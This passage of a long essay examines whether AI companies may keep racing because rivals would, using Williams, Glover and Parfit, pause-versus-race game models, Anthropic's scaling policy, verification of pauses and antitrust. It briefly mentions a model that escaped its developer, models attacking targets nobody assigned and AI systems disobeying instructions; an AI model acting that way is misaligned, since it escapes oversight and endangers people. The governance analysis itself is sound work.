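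This is a good answer to the charge that the argument permits everybody to play. In practice, however, each developer applies the rule to itself. Suppose five developers are all exactly as safe as the industry's usual level, and the rule allows only those at least three points safer to continue. Each estimates its own advantage with an error whose standard deviation is three points. The figures are the same as in the unilateralist's curse, with a 58 per cent chance that at least one developer wrongly concludes that it may continue. If the developers also overestimate their advantage by three points on average, each has an even chance of passing and the figure rises to 97 per cent.

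A stricter rule would help less than one might hope. If it required six points, the chance that at least one developer wrongly passes would be about 11 per cent for unbiased developers, but still 58 per cent for those that overrate themselves. The rule also requires a developer to guess how its rivals would respond if it left. In discussing promises to pause, Irving observes that companies tend not to act on such ambiguous, strategic evidence.

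If every developer obeyed the rule, the less safe ones would stop, and the safest would have no careless rival left to outrun. It would then have no reason under the rule to race. Being safer than rivals justifies hurrying only while others are breaking the rule, and even then the safest developer in a reckless industry might be very dangerous. A sensible rule would therefore need a fixed safety standard as well as a comparison between developers.

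An outside judge could remove the developers' bias in their own favour. In the example with the three-point rule, that would cut the chance of a wrongful pass from 97 per cent to 58 per cent. If the judge averaged four independent estimates of each developer, the chance would fall to about 11 per cent. A judge could also fix the standard before seeing the results, and order a developer to stop even when stopping was expensive.

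The choice of judge matters too. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among people able to take an action may be skewed in its favor, because others thought it a bad idea and never acquired the ability. A panel of AI companies would have this fault, since it would leave out everyone who had decided against founding one. The judge would also have to be careful about what it published. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams take more risks when they know everyone's capability than when they know no one's, so publishing how well each developer protects its models might be safer than publishing how far ahead it is.

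Even an outside judge could not yet measure the safety gap, so the effect of the word "demonstrably" depends on who has the burden of proof. Mowshowitz thinks people need a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone. If the burden is on developers, no company could pass at present and all would have to stop until somebody found a way to test them, whereas if it is on critics, every company could carry on.

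In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research that combined DNA from different sources until they could discuss its dangers. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

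## Whether "someone else would do it" removes responsibility

The microbiologists stopped together, so none of them had to ask, as an AI company does, whether stopping alone would be pointless. Suppose the company correctly concludes that its rivals would do the same work without it. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether anyone in that position is free to go ahead.

### A chemist and a weapons laboratory

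The best-known example comes from the English philosopher Bernard Williams, in his half of *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George has just earned a doctorate in chemistry. He has poor health and small children, and is struggling to find work. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on whatever George does. If George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and would probably pursue the research with more zeal. The older chemist is making the offer partly because that zeal alarms him.

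The older chemist makes the careful-developer argument. A utilitarian, who judges an act only by its effects on everyone's welfare, should find it convincing, because George's family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams thinks George should refuse.

If only outcomes matter, Williams argues, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, even when someone else decides to cause the harm. He calls this negative responsibility. This view leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions, and it treats a person's deepest commitments as one more set of preferences to add up. Williams thinks it absurd to expect people to drop a commitment they have built their lives around because other people's plans have changed the sum. He calls this demand an attack on their integrity.

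Outcomes still count for Williams. In his second example, a botanist called Jim can save nineteen of twenty captives by shooting the twentieth himself. If he refuses, a soldier will shoot all twenty. Williams thinks Jim should probably shoot, though he denies that this is obvious. He gives no formula for distinguishing Jim's case from George's, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) explains that he thought ethical life too untidy for any systematic theory. A developer that really could save most of humanity by building AI would be closer to Jim than to George.

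George resembles an AI researcher more than an AI company. Somebody else is ready to take the one post he would fill, whereas rivals may replace only part of a whole company's work. The older chemist also wants George because he would work less eagerly than his replacement, while Anthropic competes for the lead. George hates what the laboratory makes, but Amodei wants advanced AI to exist, so building it does not betray his commitments. Williams's argument therefore supports a researcher like Coxon, who resigned, but gives Amodei little reason to do the same.

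Williams warns that examples like his limit people's choices and leave out how they got into the situation. Both warnings apply to AI. Unlike Jim, who came upon the captives by accident, the founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI did not get into a race by accident, and their companies have options besides building or closing. Williams also remarks that if Jim refused, the officer would be lying to say that Jim had left him no alternative. Rivals who carry on after one company stops are likewise responsible for their own decision, but a company that says competition leaves it no choice is making the same excuse as the officer.

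Jonathan Glover, another British philosopher, replied to Williams in a 1975 essay, "It makes no difference whether or not I do it", which appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). He argues that people can overrule a moral feeling without losing their integrity. Someone revolted by animal experiments may consider the experiments' medical value and decide that the first reaction was excessive. Glover also suspects that people who refuse to dirty their hands may care too much about their own virtue. He retells a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* in which an angel uses an onion, the only thing a wicked woman ever gave away, to pull her out of a lake of fire. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them off, shouting that the onion is hers, and the onion breaks.

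### When one person makes no difference

Glover thinks whether an act is right depends only on its results, so he cannot dismiss the excuse on principle. He notes that a hired killer or the supervisor of a gas chamber could use it as well as a weapons scientist, since somebody would always take those jobs. But he thinks people accept the excuse far too readily, often because they overlook a difference they do make.

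Some people treat solving a small part of a large problem as if it achieved nothing. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a summary for students of Glover's essay, calls this a "size illusion". A donation that saves one person from a famine matters a great deal to that person, even though the famine goes on. In the earlier example of five developers with separate risks, one developer's exit lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 4 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, that saves more than 300 million lives on average.

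Other differences are too small for anyone to notice. Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. They feel guilty, so the next week each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the 100 lunches. No villager can detect the loss of a single bean, so the bandits no longer feel guilty, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concludes that when many small acts add up to a harm, we should count each act as a fraction of that harm and not as zero.

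Stopping may also have only a small chance of making a difference. Derek Parfit points out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a nuclear engineer may reasonably ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person but not the same chance of killing a million. He adds that small chances become large ones if people take them often enough. With eight billion lives at stake, even lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 people on average. Nobody can predict the effects of leaving the AI race that precisely, so a company that calls stopping futile has to argue that stopping is about as likely to do harm as good.

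*Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), a blog post, generalises this line of thought. It argues that when many people cause a harm together, either each makes a very small difference or a few make a large one, and the expected effect is much the same either way. The post replies to Julia Nefsky's criticism of Shelly Kagan's (2011) defence of consequentialism. Nefsky thinks that arguments from one person's effects fail in many cases where they ought to have force. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, also rejects the appeal to expected effects, which he finds in Parfit, Kagan and others.

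The doubters have a point about AI staff. A company with many qualified applicants may lose almost no time when one engineer resigns, so the engineer's expected effect can be much smaller than an equal share of the company's progress. The point is weaker for frontier developers themselves, because they are few and hard to replace.

Glover's best argument against the weapons scientist is about the side effects of taking the job. A scientist who accepts gives up the chance of more useful research and makes weapons work look more respectable to colleagues. A scientist who refuses on principle sets a small example and can campaign against the laboratory without looking like a hypocrite. The other candidate, if turned down, would only have complained about the shortage of jobs. Scientists who accept in order to slow the work down must also keep deceiving their employer, and the habit may spread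 to other parts of their lives.

These effects do not always settle the matter, as Glover admits. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might still do more good by taking the job. Williams had made a similar point about George, whose example would influence few people because he held no public position. A frontier developer does hold such a position, so its example could influence more people.

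### Harm that people do together

Sometimes one person's act makes no difference to the outcome. Parfit imagines two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If we look only at the effects of each shot, we reach the absurd conclusion that neither person did anything wrong. Parfit answers that an act which harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone.

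Parfit then has to explain who belongs to the set. The man would also have lived if both killers and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire is not to blame. Parfit therefore counts only the smallest set of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which here is the two killers.

If all frontier developers share a flaw that would make any of their systems catastrophic, each is in the position of one of the killers. A company that stopped would save nobody, but it would no longer belong to the group. On Parfit's view, the futility claim can therefore be true without excusing anyone.

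A careful developer might find more comfort in another of Parfit's cases. X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will soon kill him painfully. Y can save someone else's life, but only by doing something that kills the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Parfit thinks Y should do it. Y is not part of the group that harms the man, because Y would not have acted if X had not poisoned him. Similarly, if a company builds AI only because its rivals do, and makes people safer by doing so, the rivals alone are to blame for the danger.

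The comparison holds only if the company would stop once the others did. Two of Amodei's three reasons for opposing a halt have nothing to do with rivals, so Parfit's test would probably count Anthropic as a member of the group. The comparison also works badly when every developer makes the same claim. If five developers would each stop once the other four had, any four of them could end the danger by stopping. No single smallest group then exists, and Parfit admits that his test needs an addition in such cases. It would be strange if all five escaped responsibility by each citing the other four.

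*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a later post on the same blog, defends the person who sees no point in stopping. It argues that if everyone else is certain to cause the harm, trying to cooperate with them is delusional, and the fault lies with the bad actors. A moral theory is defective only if people who follow it successfully end up doing harm together. By this standard, the earlier example of four equally careful developers does not show that their theory is defective, because they failed to follow it successfully when each overrated its own safety. But people who profit from being replaceable are especially likely to be overconfident, so they should demand good evidence before accepting that others are certain to go ahead.

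### Consent, profit and risk

The captives in front of Jim are begging him to accept the officer's offer, but the people whom AI developers endanger have made no such request. If a careful company lowers the total danger, everyone has a reason to want it to continue, though that does not mean they have agreed to it. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient without permission because nobody can ask the patient, whereas governments can ask the public about AI. The behaviour of rivals might therefore justify a company in acting before anyone has given permission, but the company should also support whatever would let the public decide.

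Profit does not by itself make an act wrong. George's need for a salary counts in favour of taking the job, and surgeons are paid for operating. However, an AI company's shareholders keep the gains if its gamble succeeds, while everybody bears the loss if it fails. The prospect of profit can also bias the company's view of its own safety and of its rivals.

George would knowingly contribute to a purpose he rejects, since a weapons laboratory succeeds by making better weapons. An AI company has better intentions, because it succeeds only if the catastrophe does not happen, and it can lower the risk by taking care. But the possible harm is far greater. A 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million deaths on average.

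Imposing a risk on people can also be wrong even if nothing happens. Drunk drivers who get home safely have still wronged the people they might have hit, and it is no defence that other drunk drivers were on the same road. The excuse that someone else would have caused the harm is also often false. In the example of five separate risks, if one company's AI causes a catastrophe, there is less than a one-in-five chance that a rival's AI would have caused one anyway.

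### Two views of building it anyway

Deontologists think some acts are wrong even when they have the best results. Mowshowitz says he isn't a deontologist, but building something that might kill everyone still seems to him evil by a deontologist's standards. He doesn't rule out building it, but he demands a very good reason from anyone who continues, and people disagree about whether "someone else would do it" can be one.

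Joe Carlsmith thinks that "someone else would do it" can remove responsibility. He trained in philosophy and studied the risks of AI for about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, before leaving in November 2025 to help Anthropic design the character of its Claude models. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more. Carlsmith thinks that no company has an adequate plan for superintelligence, and that Anthropic itself might cause human extinction. In his view, the medical and economic benefits do not currently justify the danger, and the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that somebody else might build it anyway. He adds that people can give bad versions of this justification, for example if they just want to be involved.

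He joined Anthropic because he thinks frontier companies are unusually well placed to do useful things like studying the strongest models, sharing evidence of danger and supporting the right regulation. He believes the good Anthropic is likely to do in these ways outweighs the harm of its contribution to the race, though he is less sure of this than he would like. He is also wary of counting on the company to do these things when that would require large sacrifices. A world without Anthropic seems worse to him, but he admits the comparison is tricky because it requires imagining what its staff would be doing instead.

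Carlsmith thinks some people can be right to work at Anthropic even if it does more harm than good. A newcomer should normally expect to strengthen whatever an institution is already doing, but particular jobs can be exceptions. He acknowledges an argument against the importance of his own job, which is that most of the danger comes from AI systems that disobey their instructions, however well written.

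Carlsmith also considers whether Anthropic should do what it wants every developer to do, and stop. He thinks not, because some rivals say they would continue whatever anyone else did, and Anthropic's choice doesn't influence theirs. But he believes that at some point Anthropic may need to stop even if its rivals continue, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

Carlsmith makes a better case for his own job than for Anthropic. Helping to shape a model's character probably does little to speed up the race, so he doesn't need to show much benefit. Anthropic trains frontier models, so it needs to show much more. Carlsmith's main evidence that it provides enough benefit is his own judgement about what the world would be like without the company, which nobody can check.

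Carlsmith's pay complicates the matter. A reader asked why he was comfortable accepting shares, and he agreed that shareholders could lose a lot of money if the company dropped out of the race. He accepted them for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own freedom and his family, but said he might give them up later. Another Anthropic employee wrote that owning shares did not affect their decisions much, and a reader replied that people do not notice everything that influences them. But one commenter suggested that colleagues may listen more to a plea for caution from someone who would lose money by it.

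### Judging acts, people and policies

Glover warns against confusing our judgement of an act with our judgement of the person. If Jim refused to shoot because he could not bring himself to kill, Glover would think the refusal wrong but admire the trait behind it. The same distinction applies to people who build AI. If Carlsmith is wrong to work at Anthropic, he would deserve less blame than someone who never questioned the work, because he published his doubts and said that he would leave if he came to think it a mistake. An executive who stayed for the money would be open to blame even if the company made the world safer.

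Whether the excuse makes a wise policy is a separate question. Glover concedes that things could go badly if everyone decided by weighing outcomes, because most people do not reason subtly and tend to favour themselves. He answers in part that someone can consistently act on such reasoning in secret. An AI company cannot do that, and Anthropic published its argument about careless rivals in a policy that every competitor can read and reuse.

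A government could therefore refuse to accept "someone else would do it" from any developer, even if it is sometimes true, because officials cannot reliably tell honest uses of the argument from self-serving ones. Carlsmith would welcome such a rule. He writes that a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company to develop superintelligence with what people know today, and that Anthropic should be ready to support efforts to stop everyone. He can consistently work at Anthropic before such a rule exists, but Anthropic could not defend itself by saying that someone else would do it if it lobbied to prevent the rule.

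## Pausing first so that rivals will follow

Joe Carlsmith thinks Anthropic should not stop alone, partly because he thinks its choice does not influence its rivals. The many-revolvers objection rests on the same assumption. If some rivals would stop if a leading company stopped first, that company could remove much more danger by stopping than its own share. Whether rivals would follow depends on what each developer wants to do when it expects the others to stop, and on whether it can tell that they have.

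### Two games

Suppose two developers each choose whether to pause or race without knowing what the other will do. The table shows how much each outcome is worth to one of them, on an invented scale where higher is better. The two games differ only in how much a developer gains by racing while its rival pauses.

| Developer's choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause (either game) | 4 | 1 |
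| Race (assurance game) | 3 | 2 |
| Race (prisoner's dilemma) | 5 | 2 |

In the assurance game, a developer should do whatever it expects its rival to do. If the rival pauses with probability p, pausing is worth 4p + (1 − p) on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so pausing is better when p is above one half. Neither side gains by being the only one to abandon a joint pause or a race, so either can last without enforcement. Game theorists also call this game a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

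In the prisoner's dilemma, if p is the probability that the rival pauses, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), which is always one point more than pausing. A developer would therefore race even if it were certain that its rival would pause. Both developers race and get 2 points each, although they would get 4 each if both paused.

The assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when racing alone is worth 4 or more. Reassurance then can't make pausing the better choice, and only a penalty or a threat could persuade a developer to pause. If racing alone is worth 3.5, reassurance can still work, but the developer would need to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival will pause too.

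One such threat is to start racing again. Suppose the values in the prisoner's dilemma build up evenly over a year, and one developer pauses in January but will resume once it notices that its rival has not. If that takes a month, a rival that keeps racing gets 5 for one month and 2 for eleven, an average of 2.25, instead of the 4 it would get by pausing too. The rival would do better by racing only if it could hide this for more than eight months.

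The developer that pauses first risks little. If its rival does not follow, it can resume after a month and average 1.92 over the year, compared with 2 if both had raced throughout. Pausing is therefore worth trying if the chance that the rival follows at once is just over 4 per cent. If the developer had promised to stay paused all year regardless, that chance would have to be above one-third. These figures do not hold if a rival could build a decisive system during the first month, because the developer would then have no later months in which to respond.

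### Which game developers are in

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues that this description may make the race look harder to escape than it is. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50 per cent if you build superintelligence first, 60 per cent if your competitor does, and 10 per cent if neither of you rushes. You have a strong reason to rush if your competitor is rushing, but if your competitor is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction.

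Those 40 points may not be reason enough to hold back for someone who dreads the competitor's victory. Suppose extinction is worth 0, a surviving world led by you is worth 1, and a surviving world after a joint slowdown is worth the average of one led by you and one led by your competitor. With Carlsmith's percentages, if your competitor holds back, you should too as long as a world it led would be worth more than one-ninth as much as one you led. If the joint slowdown only cut the risk to 30 per cent, that threshold would rise to three-sevenths. A developer can therefore face a prisoner's dilemma because it thinks very badly of its rivals or because it doubts that waiting makes AI much safer.

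Carlsmith calculates that a further year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misalignment by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. This holds even if safe superintelligence would end both ordinary deaths and the risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 per cent of humanity, and he puts the yearly risk of such a catastrophe at 0.1 per cent. He expects safety research to lower the risk from misalignment by enough each year for some years, though perhaps not for decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, counting only the interests of people alive today, generally favours a shorter delay of a few years at most. Both calculations assume that everyone obeys the halt.

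It is hard to tell from public statements whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* uses the first label because everyone may be safer if all the labs slow down together, and any lab that slows alone risks defeat. But both points are also true of an assurance game. The two games differ in what a company would do if it believed that all its rivals had stopped, and no company has been in that position.

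The indirect evidence is mixed. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is how someone in an assurance game would see it. Musk said as he launched xAI that he would pause advanced AI if he could, which also fits an assurance game in which he expected everyone else to race. But Anthropic did not follow when OpenAI disclosed its first pause in August. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI's pause was partial and other rivals were still racing.

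Carlsmith warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling. In an assurance game, two developers that would both prefer to pause will race if each is convinced that the other will. But he also describes a developer that neither game models well, because it does not believe in the danger. It would race whatever the others did, and would not want even a joint pause.

Amodei's Race to the Top assumes that rivals respond to what Anthropic does, and Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's example also leads them to race to superintelligence. If rivals copy both its caution and its speed, they would probably respond if it stopped. However, the practices Amodei mentions helped Anthropic recruit staff, and a company has more reason to copy something that attracts recruits than a pause that would cost it sales.

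### Small steps that invite a reply

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for two distrustful sides to stop an arms race without first negotiating a treaty. He called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a small concession in advance, explains that it wants to reduce tension, and invites the other side to reply with a concession of its own choosing. It then makes the concession on schedule, even if the other side has promised nothing.

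Each step should be easy for the other side to check, and small enough that the first side can still defend itself if the other takes advantage. The first side keeps taking small steps for a while even if the other doesn't respond, and takes a larger one if it does. In June 1963 President Kennedy did something similar when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as other states did not. The main nuclear powers signed a treaty banning such tests that August, though they had been negotiating a ban for years.

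A small step is useful mainly because the rival's response is evidence of whether it would join a real pause. The step does not by itself make a joint pause safer to attempt, because it shrinks the possible gain along with the possible loss. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival would join a real pause, and that a willing rival would match a small step 80 per cent of the time and an unwilling one 20 per cent of the time. If the rival matches the step, the chance that it is willing rises to 63 per cent, which is enough to justify pausing in the assurance game.

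This works only if the step requires some sacrifice. If the sacrifice is so small that an unwilling rival would match the step 60 per cent of the time for the good publicity, a match raises the estimate only from 30 to 36 per cent.

Osgood's scheme is harder for an AI company to follow than for a nuclear power. He wanted each side to keep its nuclear weapons until late in the process, so that an opponent who exploited a concession would gain little. A company's main protection is its lead, and every pause that rivals do not match shrinks that lead.

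### Irving's conditional pause

On 3 November 2026, Irving proposed a much larger opening step in his reply to "Against SURA". A frontier developer would announce that it had stopped all its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments too. It would move the affected staff to alignment research and products. If the pause did not lead others to pause, the company would resume training.

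The company would define the pause for itself. Irving thinks this is much easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone else, because the company can fit the pause around its existing teams and disrupt less of its other work. It could then work with other companies and governments to strengthen the definition and make it compatible with theirs.

Under Irving's plan, one company stops first, so its rivals have something to respond to. A promise to pause once rivals have paused would be much weaker, because if every developer made it, they could all keep racing forever without breaking it.

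The careful-developer argument also has less force against a pause of this kind, because a careful company that returns to the race when nobody follows has not left it to less careful ones for good. But it loses ground while it waits. If it is three months ahead and its own progress stops completely, it can wait two months for a response and still resume with a one-month lead. A company only a month ahead would have to decide within weeks whether to resume, which may be too soon for a rival's board or a government to act.

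Irving argues that a company won't necessarily agree to a conditional pause more readily than to an unconditional one, even though it would give up less. The company has to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, and he thinks companies tend not to act on such evidence.

OpenAI's first pause, disclosed in August, shows how hard it can be to judge whether a rival has paused. A company that had promised to pause if OpenAI did would have had to decide whether a two-week halt to one kind of training counted while other research went on, and whether OpenAI was inviting others to join or just repairing its security. If the company had promised to pause unconditionally, it would only have had to cancel its training run.

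The decision to resume is just as open to interpretation. If the largest rival slows its training by a fifth, managers who are losing customers will be tempted to conclude that nobody has followed. A company could limit this temptation by publishing in advance what a rival would have to do, and by when, to count as following, and by letting an outsider decide whether the rival had done it.

Anthropic's training delay that autumn looked a little like Irving's plan. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post notes that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. But other capabilities research continued, and Amodei described the delay as a way of holding Anthropic to a higher standard. He did not make its length depend on what rivals did, so they had no offer to accept. Lifland wants governments to follow something closer to Irving's plan,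 pausing early to show China the offer is serious and slowly resuming development only if talks fail.

### Anthropic's promises about its competitors

Anthropic makes some conditional promises in Appendix A of its Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026).

| Situation | What triggers the promise | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
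| Competitors are careful | It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall level of protection, delaying as needed |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | It has strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement on its own and would cost it no more than it cost the competitor | Make a significant effort to do as well, but not necessarily delay |

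A model can count as highly capable in two ways. It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. Or Anthropic could observe that AI progress has doubled in speed, or expect it to, plausibly in large part because of automated research, with still faster progress likely to follow. Since expecting the doubling is enough, Anthropic could cross the threshold before anyone had seen progress double.

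Neither promise to delay applies when one close competitor is careful and another is reckless, because Anthropic is then not clearly ahead and its competitors are not all careful. The many-revolvers objection describes this situation, and Anthropic has kept its freedom to continue in it. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover, but it does not promise to.

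The promise about careful competitors also becomes less likely to take effect as their number grows, because one doubtful competitor can release Anthropic from it, however well the others behave. If there are four competitors, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of being careful enough, the chance that all four are is 41 per cent.

Anthropic itself decides whether a promise applies. It acknowledges that it will often have to use its best judgement because it lacks the information to be sure. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy) have the final say on most risk reports and on the development plans that depend on them.

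The rules are stricter when Anthropic cites its rivals' behaviour to justify going ahead. If a major part of its case is that other companies' models make the danger unavoidable, the report must also be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to protect the company's public mission. When Anthropic uses this argument and the danger from the whole industry is high, it must also compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. These rules make it harder for an executive to use the many-revolvers objection casually, but they give no vote to regulators or competitors.

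The board can also change the policy after consulting the trust. A competitor that paused hoping Anthropic would do the same would therefore depend on Anthropic's reading of the evidence, under rules Anthropic could rewrite.

### The letter and the three steps

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI, and Axios reports that it was the first frontier developer to do so explicitly. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted the world to have the option of taking more time, but they did not ask for an immediate pause or promise one.

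The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had helped shape the wording. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the statement created common knowledge about the possible need for coordination, meaning that people know about the need and know that others know. That could help a great deal in an assurance game, where a developer willing to pause may be racing only because it thinks its rivals are unwilling. But a company gives up little by signing, so its signature is weak evidence of what it would give up. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved.

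On 12 September Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

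Anthropic committed to giving evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they found, without waiting for anyone else (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the heads of rival companies responded within hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

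Of the three, Altman made the firmest commitment. He said that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he added that the company did not need to wait for a new law or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety. This was the sort of exchange Osgood had in mind, in which one side announces a step that others can check and a rival matches it. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down, so a rival unwilling to slow down might have done the same. None of the responses that Berkowitz quotes included a speed limit or a date, and he doubted whether the companies agreed on what "slow" meant.

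David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Both companies held back some training in the following weeks, but for other reasons. OpenAI began its second pause on 20 September because another model had escaped, and Anthropic's delay in November was not a reply to any rival's offer. By 5 December, five days after Amodei announced that delay, there was no public sign that another developer had postponed a training run in response.

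### Checking that a rival has stopped

Rivals can see when a company stops releasing models, but not when it stops training them. In the prisoner's dilemma where the pausing company threatened to resume, a rival gained from racing secretly if it could hide this for more than eight months. Good monitoring would make hiding harder. It would also help in an assurance game, where a company might wrongly suspect its rival of cheating and abandon a pause that both wanted.

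Amodei regards the evaluators as the main way to verify promises about pacing, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. They could see whether a training run had stopped, but could not rule out work at a site the company had hidden from them. A company that let them in would also learn nothing from their presence about a rival that had not.

Another approach is to monitor the chips. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes ways to check that computers are only running permitted models (inference), not training new ones. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the computations, or use zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a fact about a computation without revealing the rest of it. They would also need to account for chips the company had not declared. Checking that training stays within an agreed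 limit is arguably harder, but would let some training continue. Lui thinks inference checks are useful but warns against relying on them for everything.

Inference checks would suit the simpler version of Irving's pause, since the company would stop frontier training but keep serving customers. Amodei's pacing would need more than inference checks, because training would continue, only more slowly.

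Carlsmith points out that if researchers keep finding more efficient methods, developers can do steadily more with any chips that escape a pause. Suppose a dangerous training run needs 20 times as much computing as a cheat can hide, and better methods cut that requirement by two-thirds each year. The hidden chips would be enough after about two years and nine months. The pause could last longer if it also slowed research into those methods, but someone would then have to monitor researchers' small experiments and work on paper, which is harder than monitoring chips.

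### Competition law

An agreement between competitors to slow the development of their products can also be illegal. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and rivals who agree to produce less usually break it. Amodei therefore asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Constantin notes that the European Union has been unable to grant such a waiver since it abolished individual exemptions in 2004. It gives informal protection to standards agreed between competitors only if they concern sustainability.

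By 20 September, eight days after Amodei's essay, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow AI. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one.

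Lawyers and campaigners disagree about whether AI companies need an exemption from antitrust law. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes leave the companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a panel of contributors in November, and one of the answers it offered them was that existing law can already recognise genuine, narrowly tailored safety cooperation.

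The details of an agreement probably matter more than the general principle. Companies can share a method for detecting deceptive models without restricting what anyone can buy, but agreeing to release nothing for six months does restrict it, and they might also use such an agreement to keep prices high or smaller competitors out. Karpf objects to letting the AI industry regulate itself at all. He thinks the race is not inevitable, because regulation shapes what companies find profitable.

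A company that paused alone would face less risk under competition law, which generally allows a business to decide by itself to produce less. But Irving's plan would be riskier than an ordinary delay, because the company would publicly announce that it hoped its competitors would pause too. If they did, plaintiffs could cite the announcement as an invitation to collude. A waiver could therefore help even companies that never met to negotiate.

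### Developers outside the agreement

A joint pause needs to include only the AI companies that could build a dangerous system before the pause had achieved its purpose. If the three leading developers stopped and the fourth was a year behind, they would have up to a year before it caught up. If the fourth was only a month behind, it could undermine the pause by continuing its work.

The developer Carlsmith describes as not believing in the danger is the hardest to get to pause, because more trust would not change its mind. Evidence might, for example if its own models began to attack targets nobody had given them. Customers and investors could also press it to pause, but they might equally reward it for being the only company with a new model to sell.

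A government can compel such a developer to stop if it is in the same country. Carlsmith is more hopeful about domestic regulation than about international agreements, because one of the basic functions of a state is to solve problems that private companies cannot solve by voluntary coordination. He would make it illegal to go ahead with AI that might kill everyone unless a neutral third party had certified that it met clear safety standards. If the law bound every competitor equally, a company would not have to guess whether the others would pause, and one that wanted to race alone would face a penalty. The law would still not bind developers in other countries.

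## When the rival is another country

A government can order every AI developer on its territory to stop. The first premise of the many-revolvers objection, that rivals will carry on, would then no longer apply to domestic competitors. It would still apply to foreign ones, because neither the US nor the Chinese government can pass a law that stops laboratories in the other country.

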